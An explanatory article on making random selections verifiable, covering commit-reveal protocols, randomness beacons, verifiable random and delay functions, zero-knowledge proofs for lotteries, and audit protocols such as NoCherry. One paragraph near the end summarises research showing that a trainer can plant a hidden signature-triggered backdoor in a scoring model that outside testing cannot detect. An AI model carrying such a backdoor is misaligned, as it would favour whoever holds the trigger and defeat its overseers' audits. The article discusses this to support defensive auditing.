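Bob cannot see Alice's number before he picks, and Alice cannot change hers afterwards.

Blum used number theory where this version uses a hash. Bob multiplies two secret prime numbers and sends Alice the product, say 7 × 11 = 77. Alice picks 9, squares it and sends the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 4. Four numbers below 77 give that remainder when squared: 2, 9, 68 and 75. They form two pairs that each add up to 77, and Bob has to guess which pair contains Alice's number. Working out all four doesn't tell him which one she picked. To cheat after hearing his guess, Alice would need a number from the other pair. The difference between numbers from different pairs shares a factor with 77, as 9 − 2 = 7 does, so she can cheat only if she can find Bob's primes. Blum recommended a product with 160 digits.

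Larger groups use the same idea, called commit-reveal. Everyone commits to a secret number, then everyone reveals their number, and a formula combines the numbers into a seed. Suppose three people each pick a number from 0 to 3, add them up and take the remainder after dividing by 4. If they pick 3, 1 and 2, the seed is 2. As long as one person picks at random and keeps the number secret until the others have committed, every seed is equally likely, whatever the others pick. A suspicious applicant who joins in therefore doesn't have to trust anyone else's number.

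### The last party to reveal

Commit-reveal has a weakness at the final step. In the telephone toss, Alice knows the result as soon as Bob answers, so if she has lost, she can hang up and blame the line. If they then start again, her chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%, because she wins half the time on the first attempt and half of the remaining times on the second. If they started again every time she hung up, she would be almost certain to win.

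This manipulation also works when the chances are unequal. If someone could force one rerun of the weighted lottery for the training course, the applicant who scored 0.10 would have a 12.1% chance instead of 6.25%.

Blum addressed this problem by having Alice and Bob sign their messages, so that if one of them quits, the other can go to court and have the toss completed. This is realistic for a divorced couple, but much less so for thousands of applicants or for anonymous participants. The couple could also agree that whoever hangs up loses the car. That would deter someone who wants to win, but not someone who withholds a number to help a friend.

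Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no cleverer exchange of messages can remove the problem. His theorem covers two parties who must each finish with a result even if the other quits:

1. Before any messages, neither party knows the result. After the last one, both do.
2. Messages go one at a time, so at some point one party knows more about the result than the other.
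3. That party can quit if the result looks bad, and the other must then settle on a result without the missing messages.
4. Cleve lists 4*r* + 1 ways of cheating by quitting in an exchange of *r* rounds. If two honest parties always agree on the result, these ways shift the odds by at least 1/(8*r* + 2) on average, so at least one of them shifts the odds by that much.

With ten rounds, some cheating strategy can therefore move a 50% chance by at least 1.2 percentage points, and with 100 rounds by at least 0.12. More rounds reduce the bias but never remove it. Cleve also describes a protocol that flips many coins one after another and takes the majority result, so quitting affects only one flip. Its bias shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bias takes four times as many rounds.

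The theorem also applies to larger groups in which at least half the members cheat together. If fewer than half cheat, earlier protocols can make the bias negligible, because the honest majority can finish the protocol without the cheaters.

### Making withholding costly or useless

One response is to take a deposit from each participant and keep it if they don't reveal. Suppose the last person to reveal can see that revealing would lose them a 50–50 draw for a $10,000 prize. A rerun would be worth $5,000 to them on average, so the deposit must exceed that. Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu (2026), in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, point out that penalties do not always exceed what a cheat can gain. Deposits suit gambling better than public services, since a visa or a kidney is worth more than most people could deposit.

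*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) makes it harder for a participant to arrange to reveal last. Each participant hashes a secret, hashes the result again and publishes only the double hash. Everyone then reveals the single hash, and a formula sets the order in which participants must reveal their secrets from all the single hashes. With ten participants, a lone cheat has about a one in ten chance of going last, which raises a 50% chance of winning to about 52.5% instead of 75%. If five of the ten cheated together, one of them would go last half the time.

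The method moves some of the problem to an earlier step, where the last participant to reveal a single hash can work out the order before anyone else and refuse to continue if they don't like their place in it. Lee and Gee also require deposits and leave formal security proofs to future work. A draw among three participants cost about $4.46 in fees on the Ethereum blockchain at late-2024 prices.

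In Ferreira and colleagues' lottery, if a participant doesn't reveal their secret, the draw continues with the hash they committed to instead. This substitution alone wouldn't prevent manipulation, because the last participant knows both values and could choose whichever gave the better result. The lottery therefore also mixes in the hash of a later block in the blockchain, which doesn't exist until after the deadline. The last participant then has to decide whether to reveal without knowing the result, and the remaining risk comes from whoever produces that block.

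Threshold schemes remove the last revealer by splitting one secret among many people. Suppose the secret is 5. A dealer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as 5 + 3*x*, and gives three people its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two people can draw the line and find the 5. One person learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. With a more complicated curve, the dealer can require any number of people to cooperate.

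*Beyond Leaderless* (2026) describes how a group can use such shares to generate random values repeatedly without reconstructing the secret. Each member uses a share to produce a partial signature on a public label, such as the current round number. Anyone can check each partial signature and combine enough of them into one full signature, and the hash of that signature is the random value. Any large enough set of members produces the same signature, so a member who refuses to sign does not affect the result as long as enough others sign.

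The threshold has to balance two risks. If a scheme has 20 members and needs 11 of them, any 11 who collude can compute values early, and any 10 who refuse can stop the service. Raising the threshold to 15 makes early computation harder, but any six who refuse can then stop the service.

### Randomness beacons

Most organisations that hold a draw don't want to run a cryptographic protocol with the applicants. They can instead use a randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random values on a schedule. The organisation announces beforehand which future value it will use, and anyone can look it up when it appears. Michael Rabin introduced randomness beacons in 1983, with a single trusted party as the source.

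The American standards agency, NIST, has run a beacon since 2013 that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value carries a number, a time, a signature and the hash of the value before it, so NIST can't alter an old value without breaking the chain. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists possible uses such as assigning court cases to judges and choosing officials for financial audits. The agency calls the service a prototype, and in January 2025 it was still working on the reference document it had published as a draft in 2019.

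A signature proves that NIST published a value but doesn't prove that the value was random. The draft *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "beacon promises" for the things outsiders can't check, such as whether the operator properly combines at least two random-number generators. A dishonest operator could also calculate values far in advance and share them with a friend. To limit this, the design lets the operator insert outside values that nobody could have known earlier, so nobody can calculate later beacon values until those outside values are known.

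The draft's best protection lets users combine random values from several beacons instead of relying on one operator. Each beacon commits to its next value one step ahead, so no beacon can adjust its value after seeing another's. The combined result is a good random value even if only one of the beacons is honest.

A network called drand, run by the League of Entropy, spreads the trust differently. Its operators sign jointly with a threshold scheme, and its fastest service publishes a value every three seconds. Karamuk and colleagues use it for their audit samples because exactly one value is valid for each round. Even if enough operators colluded, they could only learn the values early, not choose them. They could still ruin a draw by telling the organiser a value before the list was final, since the organiser could then arrange the list to get the result they wanted.

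In 2025, the University of Colorado opened CURBy, a beacon based on quantum physics. According to Help Net Security's *CURBy*, its equipment sends pairs of photons through optical fibre to separate laboratories, which measure the photons 250,000 times a second. Because the photons are entangled, their measurements agree in a way that no prearranged list of answers could reproduce. A computer turns the measurements into 512-bit values and links each value to earlier ones with a hash. According to Quantum Computing Report, 99.7% of CURBy's attempts to produce a value in its first 40 days succeeded.

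This is stronger evidence of randomness than an ordinary generator offers, but mainly for the people in the laboratory. NIST, which did the earlier experiments behind the beacon, describes the assurance from such tests as internal to the operators. Outsiders can check the published data, but they have to trust that it came from the equipment.

Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling*, propose having a quantum computer answer freshly generated puzzles within a deadline too short for ordinary computers. A good score would show outsiders that the answers were new and random, but checking the answers takes so much computing that the method is impractical for most draws today.

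### Lottery numbers as a source

Public lotteries are a simpler source of random numbers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, picks ten volunteers each year for the committee that nominates its leaders. In 2004, it published RFC 3797, a method for choosing them with public random numbers. Eastlake (2024), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, proposed an update based on experience since then.

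The administrator publishes a numbered list of volunteers, allows time for objections, then freezes the list and names the future lottery draws that will decide the result. Once the numbers are out, anyone can put them through a published formula and get the same ten names. Eastlake argues that anyone who rigged a national lottery would do it for the jackpot, not to get a friend onto a standards committee, and the Hot Lotto fraud fits that pattern.

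A source must supply enough randomness to make every result possible. Choosing ten people from 200 takes about 54 bits, because there are roughly 2⁵⁴ possible groups. A US Powerball draw supplies about 30, so the IETF needs at least two lotteries for every group to have a chance, although Eastlake thinks 42 bits are enough in practice. Choosing one of four course applicants would need far less.

Much of Eastlake's advice concerns ordinary mishaps. Newspapers may print lottery numbers in the order drawn or from smallest to largest, so the formula has to sort them. Share prices are a poor source of randomness because companies merge, split their shares or suspend trading. The strongest source should come last, because someone with a little influence over a weak final source could work out which result each possible value would give and nudge the source toward the one they want.

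Nobody may add or remove a name after the list is frozen, because the formula divides a large number by the length of the list and uses the remainder. One deletion would change who wins, so an ineligible volunteer stays on the list and the administrator skips them if they are drawn. *A Verifiable Random Selection Process* (Thomson, 2023) avoids this problem by hashing each name together with the lottery numbers and sorting the results. Removing one name then leaves everyone else in the same order.

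Replacing winners who decline creates another opening for manipulation. If the whole order is public, a winner who declines knows who will get the place. To prevent this, both proposals have the organiser commit in advance to a chain of secret codes and reveal a new one for each round of replacements. The organiser still knows who is next, though, and could make little effort to reach a winner they didn't want.

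### Verifiable random functions

Beacon values are public, which is a drawback when results should stay private. With a verifiable random function, the organisation holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For any input, such as a taxpayer's reference number, the secret key produces one random-looking output and a proof that it is correct. The tax office could show a taxpayer the output that led to an audit without revealing anyone else's.

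Uniqueness is the most important property for a draw. IETF's *VRF* (2021) defines it to mean that nobody, even with the secret key, can produce valid proofs of two different outputs for the same input. Some versions guarantee this only if the organisation generated its keys properly.

Uniqueness doesn't prevent the key holder from working out every result in advance, because, as Yeoh and colleagues stress, publishing the key fixes them all. If the key holder works with whoever chooses the inputs, they can try many and submit the one that gives the result they want. A tax office could also generate thousands of keys and publish one that selects a particular critic. The defence is to publish the key first and then include a later beacon value in every input.

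### Verifiable delay functions and blockchain values

A verifiable delay function takes a set time to compute, even with many computers working together, because each step needs the result of the one before. Checking the answer is quick. In a commit-reveal draw, the function hides the seed until it is too late for anyone to withhold their value. If participants have one minute to reveal and the seed takes an hour to compute, the last person to reveal can't find out before the deadline whether they would win.

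In the model in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (Shang and Chen, 2026), a delay deters attackers with faster computers only if getting through it costs them more than they could gain. An attacker whose hardware is three times as fast as everyone else's, and who pays 5 cents per second to run it, can get through a one-minute delay in 20 seconds for $1. Deterring this attacker therefore takes one minute of delay for every dollar at stake, or 100 minutes for $100. Some proposed systems use delays of two to five seconds, which this attacker could beat for less than 10 cents. If several draws use the same value, the organisers have to base the delay on the combined stakes.

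The formula is too pessimistic for a draw whose inputs close on time. It assumes that finishing early always benefits an attacker, but one who learns the seed after the reveal deadline can no longer change it. The delay therefore only needs to stop the fastest attacker from finishing before the deadline. Shang and Chen put the advantage of specialised hardware at 2 to 10 times. With a one-minute window and a tenfold advantage, any delay longer than ten minutes keeps the result hidden until the window closes, whatever the prize is worth. The formula is more relevant when knowing the result early is valuable even if it can't be changed, for example if people can still bet on it.

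Delay functions were also meant to stop people manipulating random values that come from blockchains. A blockchain is a public record that many computers extend one block at a time. Each block has a hash that looks random and could decide a draw, but whoever produces the block sees its hash first. They can rearrange the block's contents to get a different hash, or discard the block and give up the reward for producing it. If the producer of the chosen block wanted the course applicant on 0.52 to win, discarding one unfavourable block would raise that applicant's chance from 32.5% to about 54%.

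Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, combines contributions from many block producers to make a shared random value. The last few producers in each cycle can still withhold theirs, so the last-revealer problem remains. Shang and Chen cite an analysis by Alpturer and Weinberg that found the possible bias to be small under Ethereum's current rules. But the bias depends on how many of the final slots one party holds, which an organisation using the value can't control. A beacon such as drand avoids the problem because its operators can't choose among values.

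| Source | Who produces it | What a dishonest producer could do |
|---|---|---|
| NIST beacon | One government agency | Choose values or learn them early |
| drand | Many operators jointly | Learn values early, if enough of them collude |
| Colorado beacon | A university laboratory | Publish data that did not come from the equipment |
| Public lottery | The lottery's operator | Rig the numbers |
| Block hash | Whoever produces the block | Discard or rearrange an unfavourable block |

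### A complete draw for the four applicants

The organiser of the training course can run the whole weighted lottery with a beacon and a hash function. Each applicant gets a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 that is as long as their chance:

| Score | Chance | Wins if the number is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 32.5% | below 0.325 |
| 0.50 | 31.25% | from 0.325 up to 0.6375 |
| 0.48 | 30% | from 0.6375 up to 0.9375 |
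| 0.10 | 6.25% | 0.9375 or above |

The draw then goes like this:

1. On Monday, the organiser publishes a file with this table, code names for the applicants and the steps below. The file also names the beacon value, say the first one that drand publishes after noon on Friday, and a later value to use if that one never appears.
2. The organiser hashes the file and publishes the hash as well, so that anyone can tell if the file changes.
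3. On Friday, everyone looks up the beacon value.
4. They write the file's hash and the beacon value one after the other and hash the two together.
5. They read the first eight characters of the result as a number in base 16 and divide it by 16⁸, about 4.29 billion. This gives a number from 0 up to 1.
6. They find the applicant whose stretch contains that number.

Suppose the final hash begins b1c70e4a, which is 2,982,612,554 in decimal. Dividing that by 16⁸ gives about 0.694, so the applicant on 0.48 wins. Any applicant with a laptop can repeat the calculation in a few seconds.

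If there were a second place, the organiser would recalculate the chances without the winner, and everyone would repeat the fourth step with a "2" added at the end. The file must also state this rule in advance.

Combining the beacon value with a hash of the organiser's own file gives each organiser an unrelated random number. If several organisers used the same beacon value directly, their draws could turn away the same people. Karamuk and colleagues also include the file's hash, and trace the method to NIST's guidance on using beacons.

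The order of events matters more than the arithmetic. If the organiser could still change the file on Friday afternoon, adding a single space could change the winner. Trying 100 such changes would give the applicant on 0.10 a 99.8% chance of winning at least once.

### If someone breaks the cryptography

These methods rely on problems that nobody yet knows how to solve quickly, though someone may find a way. According to *NIST Randomness Beacon Signature Verification*, NIST signs its values with RSA, which, like Blum's coin toss, would fail if someone could factor very large numbers. The joint signatures in drand depend on a different problem, involving elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Neither beacon relies on the lattice problems behind the newer quantum-resistant standards, so an attack on lattices would not affect them.

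Someone who worked out the drand beacon's shared key could calculate its future values and tell an organiser which list to publish. Someone who could forge the NIST beacon's signatures could trick a user into accepting a false value, but still couldn't predict the real ones, because those come from physical generators.

Draws are less exposed to future breakthroughs than private messages are. An eavesdropper can store an encrypted medical record today and read it in ten years, but a seed has to stay secret only until the list is final and the draw is made. After that, everyone is supposed to know it. Blum relied on this in 1981. Because somebody might eventually factor Bob's number, Blum barred the couple from going to court more than five years after Bob first published it. A 160-digit number is no longer safe, but this does not affect a toss made in 1981.

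Old draws need reliable records, because someone who later broke a signature could forge a false history. Independent copies of the list and the beacon value, made at the time of the draw, protect against that. Secrets that must outlast the draw are more vulnerable. If a tax office used a verifiable random function and someone recovered its key years later, they could work out the result for every taxpayer whose reference number they knew, including those the office never audited.

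## Checking the whole decision, from the list of candidates to the result

With a beacon value and the organiser's file, anyone can recompute who won the place on the training course, but this checks only the draw. The organiser could still have left applicants out of the file, listed scores the model didn't give, or given the place to someone other than the winner.

### Seven steps in order

A checkable decision goes through these steps:

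1. Fix the list of candidates. An organiser who can still edit it can drop a rival or add a friend.
2. Fix the model version and the scores. Otherwise the organiser can retrain the model until a favourite scores well.
3. Fix the rule that turns scores into chances, including what happens if somebody withdraws. An organiser can fill any gap in the rule after seeing who would benefit.
4. Name the future random value. An organiser who names it afterwards can pick a convenient one.
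5. Make the draw by putting the random value into the rule. An organiser who draws in private can run a different program, or run the right one several times.
6. Publish the result with whatever outsiders need to recompute it. If only the winners' names come out, the organiser can swap one.
7. Carry out the result. An organiser can still turn the winner away and give the place to someone else.

An organiser can cheat with a very small change, such as reordering the list. Suppose the random number is 0.694 and the organiser can still rearrange the four applicants. If they are listed in order of score, the applicant who scored 0.48 wins, but if the list is reversed, the applicant who scored 0.52 wins with the same number. Mixing a hash of the file into the seed prevents this kind of cheating, but only if the file is final before the beacon value appears.

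The organiser also needs to specify exactly which random value the draw will use. An organiser who promises only to use a drand value from the hour after noon can choose from 1,200, and about 75 of them would give the place to the applicant on 0.10. Corrections to the list need a deadline for a similar reason. Educated Guesswork points out that someone who spots an error could wait for the draw and report it only if they dislike the result.

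Choosing the model late gives an organiser even more room to influence the result, because two equally accurate models can rank the same people very differently. Kroll and colleagues would therefore fix the model and the rule before the organisation knows who the candidates are. Otherwise a corrupt tax office could guess what one person's return will contain and write an audit rule that selects it. The rule wouldn't need to name the person, since a postcode, gender and birth month may be enough to identify them.

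### Private lists

The course organiser can publish code names, but a tax office that samples high earners more heavily can't publish a list that reveals who they are. Publishing a hash of each person's name and social security number doesn't hide their identities. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so anyone who knows a name can hash it with each number and look for a match.

A random salt for each entry prevents this, but it also lets the office enter the same person many times, because copies with different salts look unrelated. Suppose the office draws ten of 1,000 entries, which should give each person a 1% chance of an audit. If 100 of the entries are secretly for Alice, the chance that at least one of them is drawn is about 65%. If one is drawn, the office shows Alice that entry, and she has no way to find the other 99.

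Educated Guesswork proposes replacing the salted codes with a verifiable random function, which gives only one valid output for each identity. An office that wants high earners to have twice the normal chance can enter each of them twice, for example as "Alice 1" and "Alice 2". If the office shows Alice a winning entry for "Alice 3", she can prove that it broke its own rule.

### Proving a secret draw correct

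A draw with hidden entries is also harder to check when the rule depends on what the entries contain. The American diversity visa lottery, for example, groups people by region of birth, and many applicants don't want anyone to know that they applied. Outsiders need to confirm that the State Department followed the rule without seeing the applications.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person can prove to a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball are different colours. The friend holds the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. The person then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the person would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. Repeating the test therefore convinces the friend that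 the balls differ without revealing which one is red. Computer scientists can build such proofs for calculations, although producing one often takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

In the redesign that Kroll and colleagues propose for the visa lottery, the draw would go like this:

1. Long before the draw, the State Department publishes a commitment to its software in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.
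2. It also commits to the data in every application.
3. A public ceremony, or a group of independent organisations, produces a random value. The software combines this with a value that the department published before applications opened and with a hash of each application.
4. The software ranks the applications and picks the winners.
5. The department publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications, gives exactly these results.
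6. An oversight body checks that the software does what the law requires.

Applicants could also put a number of their own on the form, and the number would go into the seed. If someone challenged the result, a court could order the department to open the commitments. Winners would have evidence to show suspicious governments at home that they won by chance.

The last step is essential, because the department could have produced a valid proof that it ran the faulty program of 2011 correctly.

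The redesign also doesn't stop the department from adding entries that belong to nobody. If one of them won, the department could give the visa to anyone it liked. Kroll and colleagues say it is hard to prove that there are no such entries, and refer to research on secure voting, which has to rule out votes from people who don't exist.

### Inspections that are secret first and checkable later

A visa draw can wait until the list is final. Airport security officers have to decide on the spot, and the traveller must not know the result beforehand. Edward Felten, who later wrote *Accountable Algorithms* with Kroll and colleagues, proposed a scheme in 2012 for a checkpoint that searches 5% of travellers:

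1. Before the checkpoint opens, officials choose a secret number and publish a commitment to it.
2. They roll dice in public to get a second number.
3. They add the two numbers to make the day's key.
4. When a traveller arrives, a public formula combines the key with the traveller's name and answers yes or no. It says yes for a random-looking 5% of names.
5. At the end of the day, officials reveal the secret number. A traveller can then work out the key, put their own name into the formula and see whether the officers gave the right answer.

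Both numbers are necessary. If the officials used only the dice, travellers could calculate at home whether they would be searched. If the officials used only the secret number, they could try different ones until the formula picked a particular passenger, which would take about 20 attempts on average.

The "name" has to be something that travellers can't change, such as a code made from their name and driving licence number. A smuggler could also walk through once without contraband, learn that the formula doesn't select them for a search, and return with some. Felten suggests always searching people who come back the same day. A reader of the post noticed that this lets officers search anyone by claiming the person has already been through, so the checkpoint would need a reliable record of who passed.

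Felten also shows how to include a secret list of people whom officers always search. Officials hash the names in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one code is left, which they publish. To show a traveller that their name was on the list, they reveal only the codes on one branch, about 20 of them for a list of a million names. A person searched on every trip will still soon guess that they are on the list. Searching listed people less often would make this less obvious but let more of them through unsearched.

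The scheme doesn't protect against leaks, because the officials know the key from the morning on. A corrupt officer could tell a smuggler which of several accomplices will get through. Keeping the key inside a sealed device would reduce this risk, but travellers would then have to trust the device.

### NoCherry: sampling private records

Auditors often want to inspect a few records from a collection whose owner must keep the rest private. One example is an AI benchmark, a set of test questions that the owner keeps secret so that developers can't train their models on them. Outsiders may want to know whether the questions are any good, but a sample that the owner picked proves little. Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol called NoCherry for this problem:

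1. The owner salts and hashes each item, then signs a file containing the codes, the sampling rate and the number of the current drand round.
2. The owner sends the file to several independent servers at once. Each server records the time and rejects the file if the deciding random value is already out or due within a second.
3. The drand value two rounds after the one in the file decides which items the owner must reveal.
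4. Each server signs a receipt that contains the file, its arrival time, the random value and the list of selected items.
5. The owner reveals those items and their salts.
6. Anyone can check the signatures, recompute the selection and match the items to the codes, even if the servers have since shut down. A selected item that the owner doesn't reveal counts as a failure.

An auditor can trust the selection if the drand operators who collude are too few to learn the values early, and if at least one of the required servers is honest.

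The owner signs the round number because a file may reach one server just before a new drand value and another just after it. If each server used the next value, they could select different items. In a test with three servers on a local network, they disagreed in 30 of 60 trials when the first and last servers received the file 1.5 seconds apart, and in all 60 when the gap was three seconds. With the signed round number, no two servers that accepted a file disagreed in 630 trials. However, servers reject files that arrive late. When the owner's software used its own clock to help work out the current round, all three servers accepted 126 of 140 files.

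For 100,000 items, a laptop prepares the protocol's codes in a fifth of a second and checks a receipt in about the same time. The owner typically gets a receipt about four seconds after submitting the file. If five of 1,000 items are bad, a 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of them.

### Repeated drawing and the naming rule

That chance holds only if the owner draws once. An owner could prepare several versions of the same file by changing the salts, reordering the items or adding a dummy one. Each version gives an unrelated sample. The owner could then register them all and publish only the receipt for a sample that missed the bad items. The table gives the chance of escaping detection with a 10% sample of 1,000 items:

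| Hidden attempts | 10 bad items | 50 bad items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 88% | 2.2% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 36% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

A computer can prepare 1,000 versions within minutes, so even an owner with many bad items could probably avoid detection. Heavier penalties would not solve this, because the penalty needed grows too quickly with the number of hidden attempts. If one item is bad and the auditor samples 10%, a penalty of nine times the gain from cheating is enough to deter an owner who weighs the expected gain against the expected penalty. With five hidden attempts, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

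NoCherry's naming rule closes this loophole. Before the audit, the auditor fixes the audit's name and a set of servers that must all sign. The name consists of the owner's public key, a title and a number. An honest server accepts only one file under each name. Since the auditor requires a receipt for the same file from every server, one honest server is enough to limit the owner to one draw.

The owner could still try to abandon a draw. The random value is public, so the owner sees the sample before the auditor does, and could blame an unresponsive server and start again under a new name. The excuse would be believable, because one file in ten missed at least one server in the timing test. The auditor therefore checks what every server registered under the original name. If any server holds a file that the owner signed, the audit uses that file, and the owner fails without a full set of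 receipts. The auditor accepts a new name only if every server responds and none has the old name registered. An honest owner with a bad connection can also fail this way.

None of this helps if the owner can return under another identity. Anyone can create new digital keys for free, so the auditor has to know who controls each one. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use NoCherry for a video benchmark in which each institution has one invited account. They have not yet reported results from the benchmark or tested the timing over long distances.

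### Whether the stated model produced the scores

An organisation can commit to a good model, show it to auditors, and then quietly use a different one to make decisions for customers. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) calls this model switching.

The check that takes the least computation is to run the model again. The organisation commits to the model and the applications, and an auditor who is allowed to see both recomputes the scores. This works well when the same input always gives the same output, as with the hiring models from pymetrics, which the company could run again on old applicants. Language models are harder to check because their answers can vary from one run to the next. The auditor then has to tolerate small differences, and an organisation could use that tolerance to raise a favoured applicant's score above a cut-off. Recording the seed for the model's sampling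 removes one source of variation, but the software and hardware may add others.

If the model is a trade secret, the organisation can provide a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the scores. These proofs used to be very slow to produce. According to Franzese and colleagues, one earlier system needed about four minutes per decision for a tiny network with 130 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and another would have needed about nine minutes for a large image-recognition network. While the customer waits, OATH only records the decision in a form that the organisation can't alter, which takes about a quarter of a second. An auditor later checks a limited number of decisions. For a model with 42.5 million parameters, the audit took an average of 9.7 seconds per decision.

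At that speed, generating one proof per application would take about six and a half hours for the 2,400 applications that a typical pymetrics position attracted. If proving time rose in proportion to the number of parameters, one pass through a large language model with 42.5 billion parameters would take almost three hours to prove, and a model makes one pass for each word or part of a word it writes. For now, proofs of this kind suit the small models that many lenders and employers use for scoring.

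A proof that the committed model ran does not show that the model is free of backdoors. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, prove that a trainer can hide a backdoor that activates only when the input contains a secret digital signature. No amount of outside testing would reveal it. A scoring model with such a backdoor could give top marks to any applicant whose file contained the right string of characters.

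One defence is to verify the training as well. Bell and colleagues do this for differential privacy, a property that stops a model from revealing whose data went into it. The trainer has to add random noise, and a dishonest one might add too little. In such protocols, the trainer commits to secret random values and combines them with public ones, much as Felten's officials do with their dice, so the noise stays secret but the trainer can't choose it. Verifying a simple model trained on a standard collection of handwritten digits took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the previous method. The proof convinces only the checker who takes part, so the public would still have to trust that checker. It also covers only the privacy property, so ruling out a backdoor in the scores would need a different proof.

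### What a proof leaves out

Even a perfect proof relies on the list that the organisation supplied. To guard against omissions, the organisation can give each applicant a signed receipt with a code and later publish the codes of everyone in the draw. An applicant whose code is missing can then use the receipt as evidence. This doesn't work for audits and inspections, because people left off those lists have no reason to complain. A tax office could protect a friend by leaving them out, and Educated Guesswork identifies no simple way for the public to detect it.

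A proof doesn't justify the weights either. It can confirm that the applicant with a score of 0.10 had a 6.25% chance, as the rule required, but it can't show that 6.25% was fair or that the score measured anything that matters. It also can't establish who counts as a separate person, because the organisation chooses which identities exist.

A proof also can't show that the organisation carried out the result. Somebody has to compare the list of selected people with what happened to them, and for private decisions only an inspector with access to both can do that. The comparison would be easier if the organisation published a reason whenever it passed over a selected person.

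### Whether anyone checks

One person can recompute a public draw on everyone's behalf, but each applicant has to check the list for their own entry. Kung, Lee and colleagues, in *Designing a User-centric Verifiable Lottery Interface*, studied a 2022 lottery for extra places on a popular course at a Taiwanese university. Hundreds of students each chose a code that went into the random seed, and afterwards they could press a button to verify the result.

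The researchers interviewed six of the students, four of whom had pressed the button. Two were curious about it, and the other two thought they had to press it to see the result. None of the four meant to check whether the lottery was honest. One student mistook the code for a password and used her everyday one, although every participant could see the codes. Some students trusted the result because of the progress bar, while others thought the bar moved too smoothly to be doing anything. Six interviews can't show how common these reactions are, but a designer can easily prevent the password mistake.

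The numbers from elections are larger. *An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (2024) reports that only 7% of voters who use ballot-marking machines check the printed ballot properly, and argues that even fewer would do cryptographic checks. In Estonia, people can vote online and use a phone app to confirm that their vote arrived. *I-voting*, a report from RIA, the state's information-system authority, puts the share who did so at nearly 10%, the highest yet.

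Low rates of checking can still deter large frauds. If 7% of applicants check the list and an organiser drops 20 people at random, there is about a 77% chance that at least one of them notices. Felten makes the same point about airport searches, where a few sceptical travellers would probably expose systematic cheating. But an organiser who drops one person has a 93% chance of going undetected, and a better chance if that person seems unlikely to check. Adding a friend to the list is even safer for the organiser, because every honest applicant will still find their own entry.

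The seven steps would have caught or prevented most known failures:

| Failed draw | What went wrong | Step that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Visa lottery of 2011 | The program took the earliest entries | Fixing the rule, with auditors comparing the code to it |
| Tax sample, 2010 programming error | The program reused random numbers | Fixing the rule, with auditors comparing the code to it |
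| Repeat H-1B registrations | One worker could have several entries | Fixing the list, with one entry per person |
| Irish Citizens' Assembly | An employee recruited personal contacts | Fixing the list, with a check against the invitations |
| Hot Lotto | An insider's program chose the numbers | Naming an outside random value |
| Second cut of the tax sample | Nobody recorded the seeds beforehand | Naming the random value |
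| Draft lottery of 1969 | Officials mixed the capsules badly | Making the draw from a public random value |
| Polish judge assignment | The ministry withheld the algorithm and code | Publishing what outsiders need to recompute the result |
| American single-judge divisions | The pool contained one judge | None, because the court followed its own rule |
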